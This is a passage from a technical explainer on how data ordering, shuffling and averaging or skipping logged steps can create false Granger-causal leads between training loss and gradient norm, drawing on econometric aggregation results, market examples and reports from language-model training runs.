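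Anderson and colleagues also prove that small noise causes only a small distortion. For small noise, the coefficients change in proportion to the noise variance, and the improvement in the forecast changes in proportion to the square of that variance. Larger batches reduce the variance of batch difficulty, so they should reduce the distortion. If that variance falls from 1 to 0.1 in the first row of the table and nothing else changes, past gradient norm raises the explained share of loss only from 0.746 to 0.752. A log of about 160 rows would typically still be enough to make this increase significant at the 5 percent level.

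### When hard batches come in runs

So far, the difficulty of one batch has had no bearing on the next. Suppose instead that a fraction $\rho$ of a batch's difficulty carries over, on average, to the next batch. Repeating the derivation gives a coefficient on past gradient norm of

$$\frac{(b-\rho)\,\sigma_s^2\,\sigma_d^2\,(c-k)}{\Delta}.$$

The link from gradient norm to loss depends on the difference in persistence between batch difficulty and the slow state. If the two are equally persistent, the link disappears, because it no longer matters which of them raised the last loss. If batch difficulty lasts longer, the link's sign reverses.

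For example, if $c = 1$, $k = 2$ and all variances stay at 1, but half of the slow state's deviation and 95 percent of batch difficulty carry over to the next step, the coefficient becomes 0.15. Past gradient norm then raises the explained share of next-step loss from 0.526 to 0.543. Gradient norm leads loss here because of the order of the data. A high gradient norm is now a sign that training has entered a hard stretch of data, so more high losses will probably follow.

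Developers usually shuffle their data to avoid such stretches, but the shuffling can fail. While preparing to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, developers noticed that the loss became noisier after they replaced the dataloader, the program that assembles batches. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* explains that the new dataloader read the sequences of each document in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch and cause a loss spike. The developers shuffled the individual sequences before relaunching, and the loss curve was then smooth. A file that ran past the end of one batch would also make the next batch hard, creating the kind of persistence that matters here, although Hugging Face does not report correlations between batches.

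Even a shuffle that uses every example exactly once can leave a pattern. Marin, the open lab that trained the open language model Marin 32B, originally ordered the data with a linear congruential rule, which steps through the dataset at a fixed spacing and wraps around at the end. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that this caused a shift in the training loss during the cooldown, the last part of training, when the learning rate falls and the data mixture changes. According to the report, switching to a Feistel shuffle, which scrambles positions in several rounds, fixed the shift completely. Marin also blames the linear congruential rule for its shuffling problems. However, the second cooldown used cleaner math data as well as the new shuffle, so comparing the two cooldowns doesn't isolate the effect of the shuffle.

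BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model for finance from 2023, is an older example of deliberate ordering. Its developers first arranged the financial data by month, starting in 2007, so the model would see the newest facts last. They abandoned this order after about 20,000 steps, when the loss on held-out data from 2022 had almost stopped improving. In the next run, they loaded several random shards, or large pieces of the dataset, at a time and shuffled the data within that group. This mixes the data much better, but nearby batches still come from the same few shards. The developers later shuffled everything, but they also changed many other settings and could not tell which change had made training stable. Both of the earlier arrangements could make neighboring batches similar in difficulty, which is what matters for leads between metrics.

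### Curricula, mixtures and single-domain batches

An ordering from old to new or from easy to hard is called a curriculum. Many recent language models use a simpler version, in which the mixture of data changes between stages. SmolLM3 trained on 8 trillion tokens of a base mixture, then on 2 trillion with higher-quality code and math, and then on 1.1 trillion with even more code and math, plus reasoning data. The typical difficulty of a batch can jump when a new stage begins and stay at its new level. In a regression over the whole run, this looks like batch difficulty with very high persistence.

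Grouping similar data within a batch makes the loss vary more between batches. Suppose half of the sequences come from a domain with a loss of 2 and half from one with a loss of 3. In random batches of 1,000 sequences, variation in the mixture gives the batch loss a standard deviation of about 0.016. If each batch contains only one domain, the standard deviation is 0.5. This grouping increases $\sigma_d^2$, but $\rho$ stays at zero if the domain is chosen at random for each batch. Finishing one domain before starting the other also makes $\rho$ large.

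*Datasets and Data loading*, a documentation page for the OLMo-core training library, describes an option in which every batch holds sequences of a single length and a curriculum controls how often each length appears. Tokens in short sequences have less text before them and are often harder to predict, so batch difficulty could vary with sequence length and drift as the curriculum changes.

### What happens within an epoch

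A training program usually samples without replacement. It shuffles the dataset, works through it once (an epoch), and then shuffles again. So a batch with more than its share of hard examples leaves fewer for the rest of the epoch.

*Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calculates the size of this effect for gradients. At fixed parameters, the deviations of the batch gradients from the full gradient must sum to zero over an epoch. With $M$ batches per epoch, any two deviations therefore have a correlation of $-1/(M-1)$. The same argument applies to batch difficulty. With 1,000 batches, the correlation is about −0.001, and the factor $b-\rho$ changes from 0.95 to 0.951. With ten batches, the correlation is −0.11, which is large enough to notice.

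The variance of the noise within a batch barely changes either. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) gives a reduction factor of $(n-B)/(n-1)$ for batches of $B$ examples from a dataset of $n$. For batches of 128 from 50,000 examples, this lowers the variance by about a quarter of a percent. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) points out that the earlier batches in an epoch completely determine the last one, but a regression with a few lags cannot capture this dependence.

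These calculations hold the parameters fixed, and the effect on actual training can be larger. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) compared the two sampling methods on a small image classifier, with the same initial parameters, batch size, learning rate and number of steps. Sampling without replacement substantially reduced the spread between runs and introduced correlations over time.

Repeated epochs can also create a slow pattern in the loss itself. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024) attributes oscillations in training loss to reshuffling combined with momentum, which keeps the optimizer moving partly in the direction of earlier updates. Reshuffling matters because it changes how long ago the model last saw each example. On average, the model last saw the examples in the first batch of a new epoch half an epoch ago, and those in the last batch one and a half epochs ago. If it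 partly forgets examples in the meantime, later batches tend to have higher losses. Because this pattern spans many steps, it is much easier to detect at a short lag than a correlation of −0.001. It cannot arise in a run that never finishes its first epoch, such as BloombergGPT's, which used about 80 percent of its data.

The order of examples can also have a real effect through the parameter updates, an effect that this section's model leaves out. *The Order Is The Message* estimates that about 85 percent of the cumulative gradient norm in each epoch depended on the order of the examples, even with random shuffling. The figure comes from one researcher's experiments on an artificial arithmetic task and may not carry over to language models. Still, when the data are ordered, one metric's lead over another in the log could combine a real effect of earlier updates with a false link from persistent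 difficulty.

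## What has econometrics established about averaged and skipped observations?

The model in the previous section had one row per step, but real logs usually average or skip steps. Economists have studied both cases for decades, calling averaged variables flows and skipped ones stocks. Each result depends on assumptions about the underlying one-step process, and some of those assumptions fail for training metrics.

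### Changes in an averaged random walk

A random walk is a series whose changes from one step to the next are independent, so past changes do not help predict the next one. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging removes this independence, as Breitung and Swanson recount. If an analyst averages a random walk over long intervals, each change between consecutive averages has a correlation of 0.25 with the next change.

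Intervals of three steps are enough to see why. Write $e_t$ for the change at step $t$. The average over steps 4–6 minus the average over steps 1–3 is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(e_2 + 2e_3 + 3e_4 + 2e_5 + e_6),$$

and the next difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(e_5 + 2e_6 + 3e_7 + 2e_8 + e_9).$$

Both differences contain $e_5$ and $e_6$. The products of the shared weights sum to 4 and the squared weights in each difference sum to 19, so the correlation is 4/19, or 0.21. For an interval of $m$ steps, the correlation is $(m^2-1)/(4m^2+2)$, which is already 0.246 at $m = 10$. A last-step log of a random walk avoids this correlation because the differences between its rows share no changes.

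The same weights apply to two series. Suppose the changes in two random walks have a correlation of 0.6 at the same step and none across steps. After averaging over long intervals, their changes still have a correlation of 0.6 within a row, but each series' change also has a correlation of 0.15 with the other's next change, a quarter of the same-row value. A plot of correlations at different lags would seem to show each series leading the other.

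A Granger test would not produce a false link in this case. Breitung and Swanson's formulas give the same ratio of one quarter for every pair of series, including each series with itself. Regressing a series' change on the previous row therefore gives a coefficient of 0.25 on its own last change and zero on the other series' last change. The zero coefficient depends on both series being random walks, and it can become nonzero for correlated series that differ in persistence.

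### How a one-way link becomes two-way

*The distortionary effects of temporal aggregation on Granger causality* (Rajaguru and Abeysinghe, 2012) reviews earlier work on series with a real causal link. Several economists, including George Tiao and William Wei (1976), found that averaging weakens lagged relations. Wei (1982) found that averaging can also turn a one-way relation into a two-way one.

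Suppose that $x$ is persistent and drives $y$ with a delay of one step, so that $y_t = x_{t-1}$. In one interval, $x$ rises from 0 to 1 to 2, after a 0 at the step before. In another, it falls from 2 to 1 to 0, after a 2 at the step before. The average of $x$ is 1 in both intervals, but the average of $y$ is 0.33 in the rising interval and 1.67 in the falling one. For the same average of $x$, a lower average of $y$ therefore means that $x$ finished higher, and since $x$ is persistent, its next average will probably be higher too. The past average of $y$ thus helps forecast the average of $x$, with a negative coefficient, although $y$ has no influence on $x$.

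If a large gradient norm really raised the loss at the next step, averaging could add a false link from loss back to gradient norm.

Rajaguru and Abeysinghe calculated the size of the false coefficient for a model with two series and one lag. The table gives their values when the follower has a persistence of 0.5 and a rise of 1 in the driver raises the follower by 0.8 one step later.

| Persistence of the driver | False coefficient, $m=3$ | $m=12$ | $m=60$ |
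|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −1.24 |

A driver with no persistence creates no false link, because where it finished one interval says nothing about the next.

### What averaging preserves

Massimiliano Marcellino (1999) worked out more generally which properties of time series survive when observations are averaged or skipped, including integration and cointegration. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe summarize his results. An integrated series wanders like a random walk and becomes stationary only after differencing. Two integrated series are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary, which keeps them from drifting apart.

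Most of the properties a researcher would want to learn from a log change with the logging interval, including causality, persistence, forecasts and impulse responses (the path each series takes after a shock). If one series does not Granger-cause another, this generally does not remain true of their averages.

If a fraction $\lambda$ of a deviation persists from one step to the next, a fraction $\lambda^m$ persists from one row to the next, where $m$ is the number of steps per row. With 100 steps per row, a fraction of 0.9 falls to almost zero, but 0.99 falls only to 0.37. A random walk has $\lambda = 1$, and $1^m = 1$, so it remains integrated at any logging interval.

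### Long intervals move causal information into the row

Breitung and Swanson asked what happens as the interval grows without limit. For stationary series in which the effects of each shock die out quickly enough, their answer differs between flows and stocks:

- For averaged metrics, the correlation between neighboring rows shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, and correlations between rows further apart shrink faster. The same-row correlation settles at a value that includes all the lagged effects.
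- For last-step metrics, correlations between rows also vanish, but the same-row correlation stays what it was in the one-step data.

The $1/m$ arises because only causes in the last few steps of an interval affect the next row, and their number does not grow with the interval.

Exact values are available for a simple case in which $x$ is white noise and $y_t = x_{t-1} + e_t$, where $e_t$ is independent white noise with the same variance as $x$.

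| Interval | Averaged: same-row correlation | Averaged: $x$ with next row's $y$ | Last-step: same-row correlation | Last-step: $x$ with next row's $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

At a logging interval of 100, the averaged log shows a strong correlation between the metrics but not which one leads, and the last-step log shows no link. Finding no lead in a coarse log is therefore weak evidence that no lead exists.

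Breitung and Swanson show that a researcher can recover the causes from same-row correlations only under restrictive conditions. In one of their examples, two independent series both drive a third. If an analyst averages the series over long intervals and controls for the third, the two drivers become correlated. This partial correlation is −0.5 when both effects and all the noise variances equal 1. It is negative because, when the third series is high and one driver is low, the other driver was probably high. Adding more metrics to a model can therefore create a same-row link as well as remove one.

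They prove that such false links disappear in the limit if the one-step innovations of all the series are uncorrelated, the two series have no causal link, and at least one of the two does not affect any other series in the model. The result covers averaged series, as well as last-step series if they are integrated and the analyst differences them.

### How long is long enough?

Breitung and Swanson checked their results with a simulation in which one series drives a second and the second drives a third. Each series also has its own persistence, which they varied from 0 to 0.8. They averaged the data to get 100 rows and fitted a VAR with four lags. They then tested at the 5 percent level for a same-row link between the first and third series, controlling for the second. The simulation has no direct link between those two series, so the test should rarely find one.

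With a persistence of 0.4, the test found the false link in 10 percent of simulations at an interval of 10 and in 7 percent at 50. With a persistence of 0.8, it found the link in 95 percent at an interval of 10, 98 percent at 20, 47 percent at 100 and 11 percent at 500. The simulation concerns links within a row, so these are not error rates for a Granger test, but they show how slowly results can approach the limit as the interval grows. The published version, *Temporal aggregation and spurious instantaneous causality in multiple time series models* (2002), limits its claim about short intervals to series without high persistence.

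A persistence of 0.8 is not very high for a training run. It leaves only 11 percent of a deviation after ten steps, while a model's slow state could last for hundreds. A logging interval of 100 steps may therefore be too short for these results to apply.

Rajaguru and Abeysinghe conclude that distortion is generally worst when the aggregation interval is just longer than the true causal lag. Their simulations started with 480 one-step observations. With a driver persistence of 0.9 and an effect of 0.8, a test at the 5 percent level detected the false reverse link in 80 percent of samples at an interval of 3 and in 44 percent at an interval of 12. With a driver persistence of 0.5, the rates were 21 and 6 percent. Part of the decline occurs because the longer interval leaves only 40 rows instead of 160, although they report that the basic findings held in a smaller set of experiments with the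 number of rows fixed.

However, their own coefficients limit this conclusion. When the driver's persistence is 0.95, the false coefficient keeps growing as the interval increases from 3 to 60. "Low aggregation" is therefore better understood relative to persistence than as a fixed number of steps.

When two series affect each other, averaging can also reverse the estimated sign of an effect or cause a test to miss a strong one. In one example, each series affects the other one step later, with effects of 0.8 and −0.95, and neither depends on its own past values. After averaging over three steps, the coefficient that should be 0.8 is −0.39. In another example, with effects of 0.9 and 0.5, the test found the stronger link in 99.9 percent of samples at an interval of 3 but in only 8 percent at an interval of 12.

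Rajaguru and Abeysinghe advise collecting data at intervals as close as possible to the causal lag, but admit that such data often do not exist. *Granger causality and the sampling of economic processes*, by McCrorie and Chambers, addresses the sampling problem. *Testing for Granger Causality with Mixed Frequency Data*, by Ghysels, Hill and Motegi (2013), covers tests that combine series recorded at different frequencies.

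### When skipping steps is safer than averaging

Last-step metrics lose information, but under some conditions they do not create false directions. Rajaguru, O'Neill and Abeysinghe (2018), in *Does Systematic Sampling Preserve Granger Causality*, prove that a one-way link between two stationary series stays one-way under skipping if the one-step process has a single lag. The driver's latest value then contains all the past information that helps forecast its future. A last-step row records that value, so the follower cannot improve the forecast, whereas it can when the row holds only an average.

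With two lags, the driver's future also depends on its value one step earlier. The log has skipped that value, but the follower may still reflect it. Rajaguru and colleagues simulated 100,000 randomly chosen models of each kind, with 1,200 one-step observations per sample. For stationary series with one lag, a test at the 5 percent level found a false link from the follower to the driver 5 percent of the time at every interval, which is the expected rate. With two lags and an interval of 3, it found one at the first lag 37 percent of the time. Skipping weakened the true link in both cases. In the one-lag models, the test detected the true link 98 percent of the time when every step was kept, 79 percent at an interval of 3 and 18 percent at an interval of 12.

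The one-lag condition is hard to meet in training. For example, in the earlier model of a slow state and batch difficulty, several past losses forecast the next one better than the latest loss alone does.

Rajaguru (2004), in *Impact of systematic sampling on causality in the presence of unit roots*, warns that skipping steps of an integrated series may create false causality even if the analyst differences the series. This is because the difference between two last-step values is the sum of all the one-step changes between them. In the invented six-step log from earlier, last-step loss rose by 0.17, from 2.48 to 2.65, which is the sum of changes of −0.02, −0.01 and 0.20. The changes in a last-step series are therefore flows, and they have the same distortions as averages. In the 2018 simulations, a false reverse link appeared 37 percent of the time at an interval of 3 when both one-lag series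 were integrated.

### What happens in market data

Financial markets produce data often enough to test the same link at several intervals. The S&P 500 is an index of US stock prices, and the VIX measures how much volatility options traders expect over the next 30 days. For *Does Systematic Sampling Preserve Granger Causality*, Rajaguru and colleagues took both series from 2010 to 2014 and ran a separate Granger test for each trading day, keeping one value every 15 seconds, 1 minute, 5 minutes or 10 minutes. They skipped the values in between and did not average them. Adding up their counts for 1,249 days gives:

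| Interval | Only S&P 500 leads | Only VIX leads | Each leads the other | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 781 | 97 | 124 | 247 |
| 1 minute | 659 | 114 | 162 | 314 |
| 5 minutes | 437 | 68 | 89 | 655 |
| 10 minutes | 123 | 17 | 48 | 1,061 |

The share of days with a link in at least one direction falls from 80 percent at 15-second intervals to 15 percent at 10-minute intervals. Some of the drop is due to lower statistical power, because a trading day of six and a half hours has 1,560 intervals of 15 seconds but only 39 of 10 minutes.

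False directions were less common than lost links. On 781 days, only the S&P 500 led at 15 seconds. At 1 minute, the result was the same on 590 of those days, and there was no link on 96. The direction reversed on 14 days, and Rajaguru and colleagues count these reversals as spurious and regard them as support for their theorem. On another 81 days the link became two-way, so a lead from VIX to the S&P 500 appeared on 95 days in total, or 12 percent. Some of these leads could be real links that the 15-second test missed, since 15 seconds is also a chosen interval and does not reveal the true process.

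Two-way links were more fragile. The same researchers compared the VIX with an index of VIX futures, which are contracts on the VIX's future value. At 15-second intervals, each led the other on 1,029 days. At 1-minute intervals, the link appeared to run only one way on 440 of those days.

Averaging can even reverse the apparent direction of a link. The econometrician Giles tested crude oil and gasoline prices in a 2014 blog post. In daily data, crude oil prices led gasoline prices, as expected for a raw material and its product. In the aggregated data, gasoline led crude oil, which he considered unlikely. The two effects described above could together produce this reversal if the true lead showed up only as same-period correlation while the false reverse link remained.

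Rajaguru and Abeysinghe (2003), in *Temporal Aggregation, Causality Distortions, and a Sign Rule*, compared weekly averages with end-of-week values from the same exchange-rate data. The exchange rate between the yen and the German mark should match the rate implied by each currency's price in dollars. In both the daily data and the end-of-week values, only the yen–mark rate adjusted when a gap opened between the two. In the weekly averages, the dollar–yen rate also appeared to respond, in the direction that would widen the gap.

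The direction of influence is even clearer in their example from Singapore. Buyers of new cars there need a permit, and the price of permits for luxury cars depends on the stock market. In monthly data, stock prices did not respond to permit prices, with a coefficient of −0.003 and a standard error of 0.007. In six-month averages, the coefficient was −0.088 with a standard error of 0.044, significant at the 10 percent level, as if permit prices moved the stock market. That result comes from only 16 rows and did not appear in the five-month averages, so it illustrates how averaging can create a false link but is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

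### Does no causality stay no causality?

Rajaguru and Abeysinghe state in both papers that if two series have no Granger causality in either direction in the one-step data, their averages have none either. Rajaguru and colleagues prove the same for skipped observations. The rule can hold only when causality is absent in both directions. Giles lists it for one direction at a time, which contradicts his next point, that a one-way link can become two-way.

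Even then, it also needs the two series' innovations to be uncorrelated, which the proofs assume. With no lagged effects and no same-step correlation, the two series are uncorrelated at every lag. Any covariance between averaged or skipped rows is a sum of covariances between individual steps, all of which are zero, so the rows are uncorrelated too. This proves that unrelated series stay unrelated, but it does not cover series that move together at each step without influencing each other.

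Economists have reasons for assuming that the innovations are uncorrelated. Rajaguru and colleagues point out that if the innovations were correlated, one could blame a false link on that correlation instead of the sampling. In the 2003 paper, the zero correlation reflects an assumption that the observation interval matches the causal lag. Breitung and Swanson follow Granger's later view that a true causal lag is never exactly zero, so same-period causality must come from aggregation or a missing variable. They assume that no variable is missing.

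Batch difficulty is a missing variable of this kind in a training log, and even logging every step does not remove its effect. The rule that causality absent at a fine time scale stays absent at a coarser one therefore does not rule out a false link between loss and gradient norm.

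## When does averaging turn same-step coupling into an apparent lead?

Averaging can turn same-step coupling into an apparent lead when the two metrics differ in persistence. The theorems on aggregation mostly don't cover this case, because they assume uncorrelated innovations. They also tend to describe the opposite change, in which averaging compresses lagged relations into same-period ones (*The Granularity Paradox*, 2026).

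The results below are derived from a simple model in which the program averages both metrics over the same $m$ steps and neither metric influences the other. They show when averaging can create an apparent lead, but not how often this happens in real training runs.

### Without persistence there is no lead

Suppose first that loss and gradient norm are both white noise, with a correlation of $r$ at the same step and zero between different steps. The covariance between one row's averaged loss and the previous row's averaged gradient norm is the sum of the covariances between their individual steps, divided by $m^2$. Each term pairs a loss with a gradient norm from an earlier step, so it is zero. The averages therefore have no lagged correlation, even if $r$ is 0.99. Within a row, their correlation is still $r$.

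This argument requires rows that don't overlap, but some plots show a rolling mean, which averages the last $m$ steps at every step. Neighboring rolling means share $m-1$ steps, so with $m = 10$ and $r = 0.8$, the rolling mean of loss has a correlation of 0.72 with the previous rolling mean of gradient norm. The rolling mean of loss also has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value, which accounts for all of the 0.72, so the coefficient on gradient norm in a Granger regression would still be zero.

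### The condition when the metrics have persistence

Now let a fraction $a$ of gradient norm's deviation from trend carry over to the next step, and a fraction $b$ of loss's deviation:

$$G_t = a\,G_{t-1} + v_t, \qquad L_t = b\,L_{t-1} + u_t .$$

The innovations $u_t$ and $v_t$ have correlation $r$ at the same step and are uncorrelated across steps. Both have variance 1, which only fixes the units. If the program logged every step, neither gradient norm nor loss would Granger-cause the other.

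The variance of loss is $V = 1/(1-b^2)$, and the covariance of the two metrics at the same step is $K = r/(1-ab)$. Loss has a covariance of $b^h V$ with its own value $h$ steps earlier and $b^h K$ with gradient norm $h$ steps earlier. Gradient norm has a covariance of $a^h K$ with loss $h$ steps earlier.

It is simpler to work with the total over each window of $m$ steps than with the average, and it gives the same regression coefficients. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe express the covariances of such totals as weighted sums of the one-step covariances. The same method works with correlated innovations. A window contains $m-h$ pairs of steps that are $h$ apart, so define

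$$S(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{m-1}(m-h)\,x^h, \qquad C = b\left(\frac{1-b^m}{1-b}\right)^2 .$$

Here $C$ is the sum of $b^h$ over all pairs with one step in a window and the other in the next window. The covariances needed for the regression are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Variance of the loss total | $V\,[m + 2S(b)]$ |
| Covariance of the two totals in the same row | $K\,[m + S(b) + S(a)]$ |
| Covariance of the loss total with the previous loss total | $V C$ |
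| Covariance of the loss total with the previous gradient norm total | $K C$ |

The least-squares formula for two predictors then gives the numerator of the coefficient on the previous gradient norm:

$$KC \cdot V[m+2S(b)] - VC \cdot K[m+S(b)+S(a)] = K V C\,[S(b)-S(a)] .$$

The denominator is positive, and so are $V$, $1-ab$ and the squared factor in $C$. The coefficient therefore has the sign of

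$$r \cdot b \cdot \sum_{h=1}^{m-1}(m-h)\,(b^h-a^h) .$$

It is zero in each of these cases:

- If $r = 0$, the metrics share no shocks.
- If $b = 0$, no loss carries over to the next row, so there is nothing to forecast.
- If $a = b$, past gradient norm relates to loss in the same proportion as past loss does, so it adds nothing. This is why averaging two random walks creates no Granger link between them.
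- If $m = 1$, the program has not averaged anything.

When $r$, $a$ and $b$ are all positive, every term in the sum has the sign of $b-a$. If loss is more persistent than gradient norm, a high gradient norm in one row predicts a higher loss in the next. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the link from past loss to gradient norm, which is negative in this case. So the less persistent metric appears to lead the more persistent one with a positive sign.

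A researcher might take a positive coefficient as a sign of overshooting or as an early warning, but averaging can produce one without either.

### A worked example

Take $a = 0$, $b = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$. Gradient norm is white noise, loss is persistent, and a shock to one usually comes with a shock to the other. Then $V = 1/0.19 = 5.263$ and $K = 0.8$. With ten steps per row:

- $S(0.9) = 31.38$ and $S(0) = 0$.
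- $C = 0.9 \times 6.513^2 = 38.18$.
- The loss total has a variance of $5.263 \times (10 + 62.76) = 382.96$.
- The gradient norm total has a variance of 10.
- The two totals have a covariance of $0.8 \times (10 + 31.38) = 33.105$.
- The loss total has a covariance of $5.263 \times 38.18 = 200.95$ with the previous loss total and $0.8 \times 38.18 = 30.544$ with the previous gradient norm total.

The denominator of both coefficients is $382.96 \times 10 - 33.105^2 = 2{,}733.7$. The coefficients on past gradient norm and past loss are

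$$\frac{30.544 \times 382.96 - 200.95 \times 33.105}{2{,}733.7} = 1.845, \qquad \frac{200.95 \times 10 - 30.544 \times 33.105}{2{,}733.7} = 0.365 .$$

On its own, the previous loss explains $(200.95/382.96)^2 = 0.275$ of the variance in the next loss. Together, the two predictors explain

$$\frac{0.365 \times 200.95 + 1.845 \times 30.544}{382.96} = 0.339 .$$

The partial R-squared is the share of the remaining variance that gradient norm explains, $(0.339-0.275)/(1-0.275)$, or about 0.088. With 200 rows and one lag, $F$ is $197 \times 0.088/(1-0.088)$, or about 19. This is well above the 5 percent threshold of about 3.9, so the test would indicate that gradient norm leads loss.

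The reverse link is exactly zero because gradient norm is white noise here, so earlier rows cannot predict its next average. A researcher would see a strong, positive, one-way lead between two metrics that do not influence each other.

The apparent lead remains when gradient norm has some persistence. With $a = 0.5$ and everything else unchanged, $F$ is about 11 for gradient norm leading loss and 0.2 for loss leading gradient norm. The strength of the coupling matters more. With $a = 0$, reducing $r$ from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the partial R-squared from 0.088 to 0.017 and $F$ from 19 to 3.4, which is no longer significant.

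### Why the lead grows and then shrinks

The table shows the same calculation for other logging intervals. The last column assumes a 20,000-step run for every interval, so longer intervals leave fewer rows.

| Steps per row | Coefficient on past gradient norm | Partial R-squared | $F$ with 200 rows | $F$ from 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.041 | 8.4 | 424 |
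| 3 | 0.66 | 0.073 | 15.5 | 523 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.097 | 21.3 | 360 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 0.088 | 18.9 | 192 |
| 20 | 2.11 | 0.051 | 10.5 | 53 |
| 50 | 1.42 | 0.012 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

These $F$ values leave out sampling error, which alone produces an $F$ of about 1 on average. Values from real samples would therefore tend to be about 1 higher.

The lead appears because averaged loss gives too little weight to recent shocks. In a ten-step window, a shock of 1 at the first step raises loss at every step and adds 6.5 to the total, but only 0.39 of the shock remains at the last step. A shock of 1 at the last step adds just 1 to the total, and all of it remains. The next row depends on what remains, so for the same averaged loss, the forecast should be higher if the shocks came late.

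We can't tell from averaged loss alone when the shocks came, but comparing it with averaged gradient norm helps. Each shock raises the gradient norm total by 0.8 on average, whenever it occurs, while a late shock has little time to add to the loss total. If gradient norm is high compared with loss, the shocks probably came late and most of their effect on loss is still to come.

With only two steps per row, early and late shocks differ little in their effect on the next row, so the apparent lead is weak. As the interval grows, they differ more and the lead strengthens, but it weakens again once most of the shocks in the window are too old to matter. A shock loses 90 percent of its effect in 22 steps, so in a 100-step window, most of the shocks in the averaged gradient norm have almost no effect on the next row.

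The fall at long intervals agrees with Breitung and Swanson's result that correlations between neighboring averages shrink in proportion to $1/m$. The partial R-squared depends on the square of such a correlation, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$, which is why it falls by about a factor of four between 50 and 100 steps.

The coefficient is largest at 20 steps per row, but $F$ there is half its value at six steps per row. The averaged gradient norm varies less as the interval grows, so a larger coefficient does not necessarily mean a better forecast.

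The logging interval needed to remove the lead depends on how persistent the loss is. An interval of 100 steps is long enough when $b$ is 0.9 but far too short when $b$ is 0.99. With $b$ at 0.99, the partial R-squared peaks at 0.19 near 20 steps per row and is still 0.12 at 100 steps. With 200 rows of 100 steps each, $F$ is about 28, compared with 0.6 when $b$ is 0.9.

### More lags and fixed run lengths

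Adding more lags weakens the false lead, but no number of them removes it, because the averages don't record the order of the shocks within a window. Earlier values of averaged loss help because they partly indicate where loss stood at the start of the latest window. With the whole past of both metrics included, the partial R-squared falls from 0.041 to 0.020 at two steps per row and from 0.088 to 0.072 at ten. It stays at 0.003 at 100 steps per row.

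Adding lags can still change the outcome of the test, because the $F$ statistic divides the improvement by the number of lags, and here almost all of the improvement comes from the first few. With 200 rows of ten steps, $F$ is about 2.9 with five lags, above the threshold of about 2.3. With ten lags it is about 1.4, below the threshold of about 1.9. The false lead is still there with ten lags, but the test is less able to detect it. The test would also miss a real lead of the same size.

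For a run of fixed length, shortening the logging interval adds rows and also changes the partial R-squared. In the table, partial R-squared peaks at six steps per row, but $F$ peaks at three, where it is above 500. Researchers who log more often to get more data can therefore make a false lead look more certain, unless they log every step.

Re-averaging a log into longer rows will make this false lead fade. A real one-step lead fades too, so we can't tell them apart by the fading alone.

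### Keeping every $m$-th step

If the program keeps only the last step of each interval, the false lead disappears in this model. Applying the equation for loss $m$ times gives

$$L_{t+m} = b^m L_t + \left(u_{t+m} + b\,u_{t+m-1} + \dots + b^{m-1}u_{t+1}\right) .$$

Every shock in the brackets comes after step $t$, so nothing in earlier rows can predict it. The coefficient on past gradient norm is therefore zero for any $r$, any $m$ and any number of lags. In the worked example with ten steps per row, last-step loss has a coefficient of $0.9^{10} = 0.35$ on its own past. The innovations of the two metrics still have a correlation of 0.37 within a row, compared with 0.8 when the program logs every step.

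*Does Systematic Sampling Preserve Granger Causality* proves that a one-way link stays one-way if the innovations are uncorrelated. For stationary metrics with one lag, the conclusion holds without that assumption. If $A$ is the matrix of one-step coefficients, the coefficients between rows $m$ steps apart are $A^m$. With two metrics, a one-way link means that one off-diagonal entry of $A$ is zero, and the same entry of $A^m$ is then also zero, whether or not the innovations are correlated.

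Averaging creates a link that skipping alone does not. A row of averages is a rolling mean with most of its values skipped. Logging the rolling mean at every step would be harmless, given enough lags, because each mean adds one new value and drops one old one, so the full record contains enough information to work out the loss at each step. Skipping alone is harmless because the last-step loss already contains all the information in past losses that helps predict future ones. A rolling mean does not have that property, so skipping most of its values loses information that gradient norm can partly replace.

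Skipping can also create a false lead when the last-step value is not enough to forecast the future. One such case is a metric with longer lags. Suppose that

$$L_t = 1.4\,L_{t-1} - 0.5\,L_{t-2} + u_t ,$$

while gradient norm is still white noise and $r$ is still 0.8. An optimizer with momentum might produce dynamics of this kind, in which loss tends to continue in the direction it was already moving. If the program logs every step, a test with two lags finds no link. If it keeps every second step, the forecast depends on whether loss was rising or falling, and the log has lost the value that would show this. A high gradient norm suggests that a new shock has just raised loss and that it was lower one step earlier. It therefore predicts a higher loss in the next row.

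With one lag, the coefficient on past gradient norm is 0.56, the partial R-squared is 0.081, and the $F$ statistic is about 17 with 200 rows. When the regression includes the whole past of both metrics, the partial R-squared is still 0.030.

The other case is an unlogged variable that carries the effect of a shock from one step to later ones. Call it $h$, and let

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad L_t = 0.3\,h_{t-1} + u_t .$$

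When every step is logged, past loss values are enough to determine $h$, so gradient norm adds nothing to a regression with enough lags. When only every second step is logged, past loss values leave some uncertainty about $h$, which gradient norm reduces. In this example, gradient norm reduces the variance of the forecast error by only about 0.5 percent, even with the whole past of both metrics, so detecting the effect would take a long log.

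Last-step metrics also lose their advantage if they are integrated and the analyst differences them. Rajaguru and colleagues show that the differences behave like averages, so the condition derived above applies, with $a$ and $b$ now the persistence of the one-step changes.

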